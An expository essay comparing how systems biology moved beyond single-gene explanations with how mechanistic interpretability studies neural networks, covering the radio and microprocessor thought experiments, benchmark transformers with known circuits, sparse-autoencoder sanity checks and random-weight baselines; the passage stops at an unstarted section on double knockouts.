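# What systems biology learned when mapping single pathways stalled, and what it teaches about interpreting neural networks

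## From single genes to whole systems, and the comparison with neural networks

Systems biology is the study of how the many molecules of a cell or organism act together to produce its behaviour. *Systems biology during 20 years of PLoS Computational Biology* (Alber, Birtwistle and colleagues, 2026) dates the field's recognition to about 2000, when its first international conference met and a dedicated institute opened in Seattle. Before that, most molecular biologists had worked on one gene or one protein at a time, with great success. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field that looks for the internal causes of the outputs of trained neural networks, the AI systems of weighted connections behind today's chatbots. Like the biologists, its researchers began with single parts and found that these explained less than they had hoped.

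### One pathway, part by part

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell can use to make a particular product, usually a protein. To make a protein, the cell first copies the gene into messenger RNA (mRNA), then uses the copy to assemble the protein. Proteins do most of a cell's work, such as speeding up reactions, carrying other molecules and relaying signals. A pathway is a chain of molecules, each acting on the next, that carries a signal or makes a product.

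The ERK pathway carries growth signals from outside a human cell to its genes. The signal is a protein, such as epidermal growth factor (EGF), that binds to a receptor in the cell's outer membrane. Two receptors then pair up and attach phosphate groups to each other. Helper proteins bind to these phosphates and activate a small protein called Ras. Ras activates Raf, Raf adds phosphates to MEK, and MEK adds phosphates to ERK. Active ERK alters other proteins, including some that control which genes the cell copies into RNA, and the cell begins preparing to divide.

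A phenotype is an observable trait or behaviour of a cell or organism, such as its growth rate or, here, its division in response to EGF. To connect genes with phenotypes, biologists disable a gene and see what changes, which is called a knockout. A cell without the gene for the EGF receptor, for example, no longer responds to EGF. Researchers can also combine two changes to work out the order of the steps. For example, a mutation can keep Ras switched on, so that a cell divides without any growth factor. If the cell still divides after researchers remove the receptor, Ras acts after the receptor. If it stops dividing when they remove MEK, MEK probably acts after Ras. With enough of these experiments, researchers can arrange a list of genes in the order they act.

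The work followed a rule of thumb that each gene codes for one protein with one function. Haemoglobin fits this rule well, since its main function is to carry gases in the blood. Geneticists who studied the colours of pea seeds and fly eyes had inferred that genes exist and lie in a line along the chromosome. Later researchers showed that DNA holds the genetic information and worked out how its sequence maps onto the sequence of a protein.

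Medicine had its own version of the rule. In *The Limits of Reductionism in Medicine*, Ahn, Tewari and colleagues (2006) compare physicians to mechanics who repair a car by finding the defective part. The physician looks for the microbe in an infection, the tumour in a cancer or the ulcer in a bleeding stomach. They criticise this habit but call its success undeniable. Drugs that target the ERK pathway are an example of that success. In many cancers, including melanoma, a mutation keeps one of the pathway's proteins switched on, and chemists have made drugs that block a single protein in the pathway. Sorafenib, the first to be licensed, acts on Raf, as does the later vemurafenib, while trametinib acts on MEK. Sorafenib reached patients only in 2005, so the search for single targets was still producing medicines years after many biologists had declared the approach exhausted, even though it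 had stalled as a way to explain how cells behave.

### Where the programme stalled

The Human Genome Project, which published its draft sequence in 2001 and finished in 2003, exposed the difficulty. It supplied what Auffray, Imbeaud and colleagues, in *From functional genomics to systems biology* (2003), call a genetic parts list. But according to the retrospective by Alber and colleagues, how the parts interact to produce a function remained mostly unresolved. The list was also puzzlingly short. The estimate at the time Ahn and colleagues wrote was 30,000 to 35,000 human genes, only about five times as many as in baker's yeast, a single-celled fungus. They concluded that the richness of a human body must come from the interactions as well as from the genes. Biologists have since lowered the count of human protein-coding genes to about 20,000, which strengthens the argument.

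Weng, Bhalla and Iyengar, in *Complexity in Biological Signaling Systems*, described signalling pathways as interacting to form complex molecular networks, the webs of interactions among a cell's genes, proteins and metabolites (the small molecules of its chemistry). In *Emergent properties of networks of biological signaling pathways* (1999), Bhalla and Iyengar studied what such networks can do that single pathways cannot. They joined several pathways in a computer simulation, using reaction constants from experiments. The joined pathways combined signals that arrived on different timescales, gave different outputs for inputs of different strength and duration, and contained self-sustaining feedback loops. Some of this feedback produced bistability, which means that the system can rest in either of two states and stay there after the signal that moved it has ended. No single protein keeps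 the system in its state. However, a simulation shows only what the known reactions can do, and living cells might not use this capability.

*Signaling and circuitry of multiple MAPK pathways* reports measurements of mRNA across the whole genome in real yeast cells, with 383 strongly regulated genes arranged by their behaviour in 46 experimental conditions. The responses for mating and for growing in long filaments, which involve the ERK relatives Fus3p and Kss1p, overlapped in function, although a textbook would draw them as two separate chains. The textbook chapter *Perspectives for the Future* adds that the same signalling protein, switched on in the same cell through different receptors, often leads to different responses, perhaps because it stays active for a shorter or longer time. On that evidence, a description of ERK's function is incomplete unless it specifies the cell, the signal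 and how long ERK stays active.

Ahn and colleagues write that a single mutation cannot, in general, explain cancer, asthma or atherosclerosis (the hardening of the arteries). Their best data are on blood pressure. In a long-running American study of heart disease, men aged 35 to 64 with a systolic pressure above 140 were twice as likely to develop the disease as men with lower pressure. Yet most Americans do not have high blood pressure, and up to 30% of coronary artery disease occurs in people whose pressure is normal. Doctors who look at one risk factor at a time can catch those cases only by lowering the threshold for treatment. An official US committee lowered the diastolic threshold from 105 in 1977 to 80 in 2003. As a result, many people are treated for a disease they would never have had. This is a fair argument against considering one risk factor at a time, but a weaker one for systems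 biology, because the paper's worked example of that approach succeeding is about how a bacterium swims rather than how to treat a patient.

### Modules, cycles and traffic

One of the earliest and most influential proposals came in December 1999, when Leland Hartwell, John Hopfield, Stanislas Leibler and Andrew Murray published an essay urging biologists to adopt a unit between the molecule and the cell. They called it the functional module, a set of interacting molecules whose function is separable from those of other modules. For example, when a yeast cell detects a potential mate's pheromone, several proteins acting together amplify the faint signal. Modules stay separate either in space, like the ribosome, where the cell assembles proteins, or by chemical specificity, like a signalling pathway whose members react mainly with one another.

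The essay gives tests for whether a module is real. Biochemists can rebuild it from purified parts in a test tube, as they had done for protein synthesis and DNA replication. They can transplant it, as when cells that normally never fire produced electrical impulses after being given the channels and pumps of nerve and muscle cells. Or a theorist can write a mathematical model of the module and check its predictions, as Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley had done for the nerve impulse in 1952, when nobody knew anything about the proteins responsible. Hartwell's group took much of its vocabulary (amplification, error correction, coincidence detection) from engineering, but wrote that even an engineer who could design many amplifiers would struggle to deduce the wiring of an unknown one from its inputs and outputs. Yuri Lazebnik's essay on biologists and a broken radio later made this worry famous.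 The group also granted that one molecule may belong to different modules at different times, which is awkward because the boundary of a module then depends on when one looks.

Where Hartwell's group offered a unit, Ideker, Galitski and Hood (2001), in *A New Approach to Decoding Life*, offered a procedure. It has four steps:

1. List the components of the system, and write a first mathematical model of how they interact.
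2. Perturb the components systematically, for example by knocking out each gene in turn, and measure the response of as many molecules as possible.
3. Compare the measurements with the model's predictions, and revise the model where they disagree.
4. Where several revised models fit equally well, choose new perturbations on which they differ, and go round again.

Their own example was a pathway geneticists already knew well, the one yeast uses to digest the sugar galactose. Ideker and colleagues made nine strains, each lacking one of nine galactose genes, and grew them and normal yeast with and without galactose, which gave 20 conditions. Out of about 6,200 mRNAs, 997 changed significantly in at least one condition, and only a handful of those belong to the pathway. The other 990 or so changes do not necessarily represent 990 direct connections, because a changed mRNA may lie many steps away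 from the missing gene. Still, the textbook diagram explained almost none of them, and neither did the team's own model, which included 3,026 interactions from public databases.

The procedure did better inside the pathway. The model predicted that, with galactose present, losing an enzyme would not change the activity of the other galactose genes. This prediction failed for two enzymes, the products of *GAL7* and *GAL10*. Knocking out either gene blocks the processing of an intermediate, galactose-1-phosphate, which then builds up, so Ideker and colleagues guessed that this substance or one like it affects the genes' activity. To test this, they knocked out *GAL10* together with *GAL1*, whose enzyme makes the intermediate. The unexplained changes disappeared, as the revised model predicted. This is a modest result, one feedback in one pathway, but finding it took an unexpected measurement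 and a second knockout, because single knockouts would have left the explanation ambiguous.

Kitano (2002), in *Systems Biology*, set out what a biologist would have to know at the end of all this. A complete list of genes and proteins is like the parts list of an airplane, and a diagram of their connections is like a road map, when what one wants to know is the traffic: why it flows as it does and how to control it. Kitano accordingly asked for four kinds of knowledge:

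- the structure of the system, meaning its interactions and the physical structures they affect;
- its dynamics, or how it behaves over time under various conditions;
- the methods of control that keep the cell's state in order, and that a doctor might use;
- the methods of design by which one could build or modify a system with chosen properties.

None of this was wholly new. Kitano traced the ambition to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's work on control in the 1940s, and Auffray and colleagues had to answer critics who saw systems biology as only a new name for the physiology of the previous fifty years. They replied, reasonably, that physiologists had never been able to measure most of the parts at once.

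### Three moves that can succeed or fail separately

These programmes bundle together three changes in what counts as an explanation.

When biologists moved from studying parts to studying molecular networks, they began to look for the pattern of interactions that produces a phenotype instead of a responsible gene. The galactose study and the large maps of protein contacts that followed it are examples.

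When biologists moved from fixed parameters to robustness, they stopped assuming that a cell works because each of its quantities has the right value. A function is robust if it persists when parts, parameters or surroundings change. Ideker and colleagues describe experiments in which Uri Alon's group varied the concentrations of enzymes in the bacterium *E. coli* over two orders of magnitude. The bacteria's usual rate of tumbling changed, and so did the time they took to settle down after a dose of an attractive chemical, but they still returned almost exactly to their tumbling rate from before the dose. Biologists then have to explain why this return does not depend on the exact amounts of the enzymes.

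The third move is phenotype-level prediction, which means predicting what the whole cell will do without tracing every mechanism. Kitano's example is flux balance analysis, which calculates the steady flow of material through a cell's metabolism from the structure of its reactions, without knowing how fast each reaction runs. Researchers used it to predict how *E. coli* would switch between metabolic routes on different nutrients, and experiments confirmed the prediction.

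A biologist can accept any of these moves without the others. Someone who draws ever larger maps may still believe that every rate constant matters, and someone who forecasts growth rates may care little about maps. Scientists still dispute whether systems biology as a whole kept its promises, but the answer may differ from move to move.

### What interpretability researchers take apart

Most language models today are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is thousands of entries long in a large model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component.

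Attention heads move information from one token to another. For each token, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query *q* of token *i* with the key *k* of each token *j* up to and including *i*, and gives token *j* a share proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*), where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The shares add up to one. The head then sums the tokens' values, each weighted by its share. This can, for example, move information from a name to a pronoun that refers to it.

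The other component is a block of simple units called neurons, which processes each token separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the token's vector and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. Heads and neurons both add their results to the token's vector, and the next layer takes the updated vector as its input. After the last layer, the transformer converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

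A transformer's weights are the numbers by which it multiplies its vectors, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one text to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text, and they differ for every text. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts all of them slightly, so that the token that really came next in the training text becomes more probable. Developers design this training process. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers do not design the resulting capabilities and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms behind them.

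Their review describes reverse engineering a neural network in three steps: decompose it into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The first step is hard because a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things, whole layers are too coarse, and some representations seem to span more than one layer. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that each appear to represent one concept or property and may spread over many neurons. To find them, they commonly train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary neural network that rewrites the first network's internal activity as a few active features from a large set. Sharkey and colleagues caution that current decomposition methods lack a solid theoretical foundation.

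Once researchers have identified the parts, they look for circuits. In interpretability, a circuit is a subset of a neural network's components and connections that reproduces most of the network's performance on one task. Biologists use the word for a small set of interacting molecules. Interpretability researchers usually test a circuit by ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's activity and seeing what changes, much as geneticists do when they knock out a gene.

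A small transformer that does clock arithmetic shows why guessing how a network works is not enough. On a twelve-hour clock, nine plus five makes two, and a person gets there by adding the numbers and subtracting twelve. Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a transformer that had learned a larger version of this sum. It represented each number by sines and cosines, in effect as an angle on a circle, and combined the angles. Nobody had programmed it to do this, and the researchers understood the method only afterwards.

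### Why anyone compares the two

Biologists and interpretability researchers can't assume that somebody gave each part a job, as an engineer opening an unfamiliar machine can. Today's cells evolved through changes to modules that already worked, and training adjusts all the weights of a neural network at once, using only the final output as a guide. In both cases the investigator has to find out what the parts are before asking what they do. Hartwell's group noticed the likeness in 1999, long before the interpretability researcher Chris Olah drew analogies with biology. They chose artificial neural networks as an engineered counterpart to the messy intermediate steps of living cells because, they wrote, the networks' intermediate calculations have no obvious meaning and depend on random noise in training.

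Genes have proved a much better unit of analysis than neurons, because they are discrete and heritable and a geneticist can delete one cleanly. But biologists had far less complete measurements. Ideker and colleagues could measure mRNA only as an average over a population of cells, and in their galactose study about half of the 30 proteins whose amounts changed showed no change in mRNA. An interpretability researcher with access to the weights can read every activation exactly, change any one of them and run the same input again. Sharkey and colleagues call this degree of access and control impossible in biological systems. So if explanation by single parts also stalls in neural networks, a shortage of measurements cannot be the reason.

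## Testing the methods on a radio, a microprocessor and other known machines

If more measurements would not help, the methods may be at fault. Researchers can check a method by trying it on a machine they already understand, because they know what it should find. Biologists have done this with a radio, though only as a thought experiment, and neuroscientists have done it with a simulated microprocessor. Interpretability researchers build small neural networks for this purpose.

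### The broken radio

Yuri Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), he recalls fearing as a new assistant professor that others would discover everything before his laboratory opened. An older colleague, David Papermaster, told him not to worry, because every field developed the same way. At first a few scientists discuss an obscure problem at leisure. Then somebody makes an unexpected discovery, and many others rush into the field and draw clear diagrams that seem to explain everything and point to drug targets. Later the diagrams fail, as do most of the drugs, but scientists keep publishing papers. By 2002 biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on apoptosis. They had written more than 23,000 on a single protein, the tumour suppressor p53, yet its function only seemed more mysterious. Lazebnik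 described a paradox in which biologists understood a process less as they learned more facts about it.

Since this happened in so many fields, he suspected a general flaw in how biologists approach problems. A school mathematics teacher had once advised him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he chose an old transistor radio. It had about a hundred components, roughly as many as a fairly complex signalling pathway has molecules, and like a pathway it converts a signal from one form into another.

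Lazebnik's imaginary biologists know only that a radio is a box that should play music. They buy a large supply of identical working radios, open them, and sort the parts by shape, size and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time, or fire metal particles at the radios from close range and examine the ones that fail. By luck, a postdoc finds a wire whose removal stops the music. The wire leads to a long extendable metal object, which is named the Most Important Component (Mic). A graduate student elsewhere finds a graphite object, names it the Really Important Component (Ric), and shows that the radio can play without Mic. The two camps fight until somebody discovers a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. Mic and Ric are aerials, and the switch changes the waveband. The biologists still don't know what an aerial is, although all their findings are true.

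They can sometimes repair a radio with this catalogue. If a part that is red in working radios is black and smells burnt, they replace it. Lazebnik thinks such successes explain why drug companies keep asking for a target. But his radio had tunable components. When several of these are slightly out of tune, the radio fails although every part looks normal and every connection is in place. Removing parts cannot reveal this fault, because no part is missing or broken.

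An engineer could fix the radio, and Lazebnik attributed the difference to the language each field uses. Biologists draw the protein they study in the middle of the page and connect it to everything else with arrows. An engineer's circuit diagram follows fixed rules, so any other engineer reads it the same way and can recognise a familiar unit such as an amplifier. It also gives values such as the capacity of each capacitor, so engineers can calculate what the device will do. Lazebnik wanted descriptions of cells to be as standard and quantitative as a circuit diagram. He expected colleagues to object that cells are too complex, and answered that a method that fails on a radio is unlikely to work on something more complex. To those who thought biologists still knew too little, he replied that without a formal description they could not tell what they needed to measure.

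The essay is satire, and nobody ran the experiment. Its engineer also has an advantage besides language, because he already knows what a radio does and how people usually build one. (Lazebnik's own radio stayed broken, partly because its circuit diagram was lost.) *Can a plant biologist fix a thermostat?* (Michael, 2025) credits the essay's call for a standard language with leading to ontologies, the controlled vocabularies that databases use to describe genes. This gives the essay too much credit, since the best known ontology, the Gene Ontology, is older than the essay, and a vocabulary supplies standard terms but not the quantities.

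### Machines that nobody designed

Unlike a radio, a cell has no designer, and Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, thinks this limits what biologists can learn from engineers. Kamoun imagines aliens with unlimited research grants who measure every signal in a smartphone and describe it perfectly in mathematical models. They still cannot explain why its keyboard begins with QWERTY, because the order comes from an early typewriter and does nothing for the phone. One alien works it out by collecting many phones, noticing that some keyboards begin with AZERTY, and coming across old typewriters in an antique shop.

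This is a good argument for comparing related species, but it hardly answers Lazebnik, who asked how to repair the device, because a repairer can replace a keyboard without knowing its history. More practically, Kamoun also points out that programmers write new apps without understanding a phone's electronics, and that biologists can likewise change an organism they only partly understand by editing its genome.

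The lack of a designer looks more serious in light of an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, which Schultz (2023, *mSphere of Influence*) discusses alongside Lazebnik's essay. Bird and Layzell built hardware that could change its own wiring, and used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best designs so far, to search for a circuit that oscillates at a chosen frequency. They ruled out capacitors, which engineers normally use to set the timing. Half of the runs came within 1% of the target frequency. But the circuits looked like no known oscillator, did not oscillate in simulation, and stopped working when somebody unplugged a nearby soldering iron.

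Bird and Layzell unplugged components at random, much like Lazebnik's biologists, before they realised that they had evolved a radio. It used a long track on the circuit board as an aerial and picked up oscillations from a nearby computer. Once they knew it was a radio, they quickly identified its parts, but their formal language as engineers had been of little use until they guessed what kind of machine it was. Nobody designs the inner workings of a neural network either, so interpretability researchers should expect the same trouble.

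### Three games on one chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, turned Lazebnik's joke into a real experiment. They studied the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed it under a microscope, traced its 3,510 transistors and built a simulator accurate enough to run games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor and disable any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with the neurons of a human brain. The behaviours they studied were the start-up of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

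Any student of computer engineering knows what a good explanation of this chip looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on the parts that carry it out. For example, the arithmetic unit may add the contents of two registers, small stores that hold one byte each. The arithmetic unit contains adders, the adders consist of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead anyone towards this account. Most of their analyses produced results that look publishable:

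| Analysis | Result | What the researchers already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors into types by their connections | Several types, such as one that stores the chip's state | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | The tuned examples have no direct connection with brightness |
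| Correlate the activity of 64 transistors | Very weak correlations between pairs, strong ones across the group, as in brains | The underlying interactions are very simple |
| Average the activity of neighbouring transistors | Rhythms that differ by region, as in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | Registers affect the accumulator (the register for results), but in Pitfall the accumulator does not affect the registers | The first finding is true and the second false |
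| Reduce all activity to six components | Some components follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip computes |

In the best-known experiment, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors in this way made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) A researcher who treated the chip like a brain might wrongly conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is dedicated to that game.

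But the transistor may belong to an adder that Donkey Kong uses during start-up and the other two games do not, and a fourth game might need it too. The experiment correctly shows that the game depends on the transistor, but not what the transistor does. The transistor seems specific to Donkey Kong only because of the three games chosen for the test. Jonas and Kording suggest that researchers would learn more from such experiments if they also controlled the code, for instance by making the chip repeat a single mathematical operation.

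Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016) reports that when Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop, some of the audience said they had thought of the same idea years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains have spare circuits that compensate for damage, evolution shaped them over millions of years, and they have no separate software, because their connections store what they have learned.

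Spare circuits make the effects of damage even harder to interpret, so pointing to them does not defend the methods. Sejnowski's point about software is stronger. A general-purpose chip can run any game, so one would not expect a transistor to be specific to Donkey Kong, whereas part of a brain might specialise in recognising faces. A component of a neural network could likewise serve a single task in principle, but researchers would need more than an ablation to show that it does.

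Jonas and Kording agree that we should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains, but they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains. They think better theories would have been the most obvious help, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. Bird and Layzell solved their puzzle in the same way.

It is less clear how to measure success. Lazebnik's standard was whether the investigator could repair the radio. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes a stricter standard, that the investigator must be able to compress the system into a short description that preserves what matters about it. A simulation of the whole system does not count, so by this standard the 6502 simulator does not explain the chip, even though it runs the games.

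*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gaps in work on neural networks. Researchers have been tempted to assume that a network uses any information they can read from its activations, which is the same mistake as inferring a transistor's role from its tuning to brightness. They have also used interventions to show that a component matters without finding out what it does, just as removing a transistor stopped Donkey Kong from running without revealing the transistor's function.

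### Transformers with a known answer

Interpretability researchers can make their own test machines. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. Since researchers know the program, they can check whether an interpretability method recovers it. However, the compiled weights look quite unlike trained weights, and nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

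*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers, each trained to contain a known circuit. The researchers start with a compiled transformer and run it on two inputs. They copy one component's activation from the first run into the second and record how the output changes. Then they make the same swap in the matching part of a new transformer and train it so that its output changes in the same way. They also penalise any contribution from components outside the intended circuit. The new transformer's weights and activations are closer to those of an ordinary transformer than the compiled one's are.

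ACDC tries removing each connection in turn and keeps those that affect the output. On these transformers, it was substantially better at finding the true circuits than Subnetwork Probing, which learns which parts to remove. There was no statistically detectable difference between ACDC and a method that estimates the importance of connections from gradients. Such a ranking would mean little without known circuits, because researchers could only compare the methods' answers with one another.

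The transformers in *InterpBench* are closer to the easiest case for a method than the hardest, because each contains one small algorithm, while a language model performs many subtasks at once. *InterpBench* argues that the collection provides a "worst-case analysis", meaning that a method that fails on these transformers will not give faithful results on large language models. Failure is a bad sign, unless the transformers' unusual training caused it, but success is only weak evidence that a method would work on a language model.

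Researchers still use these transformers in 2026. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions of 163 components in 84 of the circuits, to test whether AI agents can work out what each component does. The agents are less likely to have memorised these circuits than the famous ones in the research literature. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses the transformers alongside circuits from GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. The GPT-2 circuits are a weaker standard because they came from earlier interpretability research, and a new method that agrees with them may share that research's errors.

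Making more of these transformers is hard. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports an attempt to add 30 that produced eight. One program did not compile in time, and 21 transformers did not reproduce the behaviour of their source programs after training. The eight presumably came from the programs that are easiest to train, so the known machines may be unrepresentative as well as small.

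Features can have known answers too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions. Every activation was a sum

**x** = Σ *b*ᵢ*c*ᵢ**f**ᵢ,

where **f**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *c*ᵢ is its strength, and *b*ᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not. About 20 features were active at a time. Korznikov and colleagues then trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on these activations, and set both the total number of features and the number active at once to the correct values.

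When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, closely matched only three of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%, so the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much rarer than others, as they are in practice. TopK now found 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common features, although all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations well from the wrong features. However, the experiment assumes that real activations are sums of sparse features. If they are not, we can learn little about language models even from TopK's success.

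### Controls made of random weights

Researchers can test a method on a neural network of any size by making a copy, replacing its trained weights with random ones, and applying the method to it. The known answer is then much simpler, because the random copy has learned nothing. Any explanation of what it has learned must be false.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the brain that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number and some came out positive by chance. The paper collects similar false positives from interpretability, where researchers have obtained plausible features and even circuits from random neural networks.

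One of its examples is *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. Another language model then described each feature in words, and the feature scored well if a language model could use the description to recognise where the feature was active. In many settings, the trained and random transformers had similar scores. The gap was wider for the smallest transformers, which fits an earlier finding by Trenton Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguish trained from random single-layer transformers.

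A possible reason is that text already has a sparse structure, because most concepts appear rarely, and random layers may preserve it. The autoencoder would then be describing real structure that came from the text, not from training. However, Heap and colleagues found that features in random transformers mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while features in the later layers of trained transformers responded to a wider range.

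Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder rather than the language model. In one version they fixed the direction of every feature at random, and in another they let each direction move only a limited distance from its random start. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test of editing what the language model represents, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. These scores are poor evidence that the fully trained autoencoders found better features, although they may have.

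*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to make the comparison with random weights a routine statistical test. The researcher chooses a score, such as the accuracy of a probe, which is a simple classifier that tries to read a property from a neural network's activations. The researcher computes it for the trained neural network and for *B* randomised copies, and then calculates

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained one) / (*B* + 1).

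A small *p* means that random weights rarely produce a score that good. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test doesn't need many copies.

The paper tries the test on BERT, a Google language model from 2018, with 100 random copies. Probes on every layer could tell whether a film review was positive or negative much better than guessing, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. The other layers may well contain the information, but much of it is already present in the words and survives a pass through random layers, so doing better than guessing doesn't show that the network learned it.

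A probe for the locations of places gave a better result. The researchers used a Pythia model with 160 million weights and kept its trained embeddings, the vectors with which it first represents each token, but randomised the layers that follow. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. This fell to about 38% after the random layers, while the last trained layers did significantly better, so training had added something beyond the embeddings. If the embeddings had been random too, the comparison could not have separated their contribution from that of the later layers. The researchers therefore ask others to report what they randomised.

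The paper also wants researchers to say in advance which questions *q* about the neural network their explanation should answer, which explanations *e* they will consider, and how they will measure the error *D*. The best explanation is then the one with the lowest average error,

*L*(*e*) = E[*D*(true answer to *q*, answer that *e* gives to *q*)],

and researchers should report how large this error is and how much it varies with the data and settings. One could reply that the false positives come from bad methods and that better methods will get rid of them. The paper's answer is that many of the improvements so far, including random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. It exempts exploratory work, where the aim is to come up with hypotheses.

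An explanation that passes the test can still be wrong, because the test rules out only explanations that random weights would also have produced. For example, if either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, a circuit containing just one of them can reproduce it perfectly, and comparing that circuit with random copies will not reveal the other component. To find it, researchers have to intervene on the components of the trained network itself.

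## Removing parts one at a time and in combination

Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes, and geneticists have deleted them one at a time to see which ones the cell needs. The cell can survive the loss of any one of roughly 80% of them. Many of the deletions that changed nothing must have been misleading, since hardly anyone believes that four fifths of the genes are useless. Biologists then removed genes in pairs, which required robots and millions of strains. Interpretability researchers have begun to do the same with the parts of neural networks.

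### What a single removal can hide

A knockout may have no visible effect because the gene plays no part in the trait. But the result looks the same if another part takes over the missing gene's work, if the effect is too small to measure, or if the gene matters only in conditions that the researcher did not try. Untried conditions explain many of these results. Chuang, Hofree and Ideker (2010), in *A Decade of Systems Biology*, report that only about 20% of yeast genes are essential in a rich broth, but that about 97% matter under at least one stress. For example, a strain that cannot make a certain amino acid grows well in a broth that contains it. They therefore warn against confusing redundancy with robustness, because a cell that survives a deletion in a rich broth may have no backup for the missing gene.

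Large effects can also be misleading. A cell without working ribosomes stops growing, dividing and responding to pheromones, so all of these traits depend on the ribosome genes, but only in the way that every programme on a radio depends on the power supply. Many of the 1,560 transistors whose removal stopped all three games in Jonas and Kording's study probably play a similarly general role. In a language model, an early component whose output every later layer uses will look important for any task a researcher picks. An easy way to check for this is to ablate the component on unrelated tasks as well.

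Interpretability researchers also have to decide what to put in place of the activity they remove. Zero is the simplest choice, but the later layers may never have received a zero there during training, so the output can go wrong for reasons that have little to do with what the component computes. Many researchers therefore substitute the component's average activity over many texts, which removes only what was specific to the current text. Geneticists face a similar choice between deleting a gene and weakening it, and the yeast maps show that the two can give opposite results.

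### Copies and substitutes

In 2001 the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued that their colleagues were using the word "redundancy" for two different things. A system is redundant if it contains copies of a part, and degenerate if structurally different parts can do the same job, as a train and a bus can both get a commuter to work. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* gives the genetic code as the classical example of degeneracy, because several three-letter sequences of DNA specify the same amino acid.

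*Resilience and active inference* quotes a definition in which degenerate parts are interchangeable in some conditions but have distinct roles in others. A researcher can therefore expose them by knocking out one at a time under different conditions. This doesn't work with exact copies, because the remaining copy does everything the missing one did, at least if one copy makes enough of the product.

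Researchers can also easily misjudge which parts are substitutes. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) studied a published simulation of the nerve circuit that makes a fly walk. Earlier researchers had found that the simulation still produces the walking rhythm with just 148 of its 4,604 neurons: the neuron that receives the stimulus, 144 motor neurons and three neurons in between. Removing one of those three, neuron 1167, caused an average loss of rhythm of 0.912 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each of the three has a partner of the same type on the other side of the body, which looks like a natural spare, but replacing neuron 1167 with its partner left the loss at 0.912. Neuron 86, a structurally different neuron of another type, was a fairly good substitute in this simulation, reducing the loss to 0.078.

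Cancer doctors use degeneracy to kill tumors. Cells have several chemically different ways to repair their DNA, and many breast cancers have lost one of them through mutations in *BRCA1* or *BRCA2*. Chuang and colleagues describe drugs, experimental at the time but now prescribed, that block PARP, an enzyme in another repair route. A healthy cell survives without PARP because it still has the route that depends on the *BRCA* genes, but a cancer cell that has lost both routes dies. Removing one gene at a time from a healthy cell would not have revealed this weakness.

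### Scoring a double knockout

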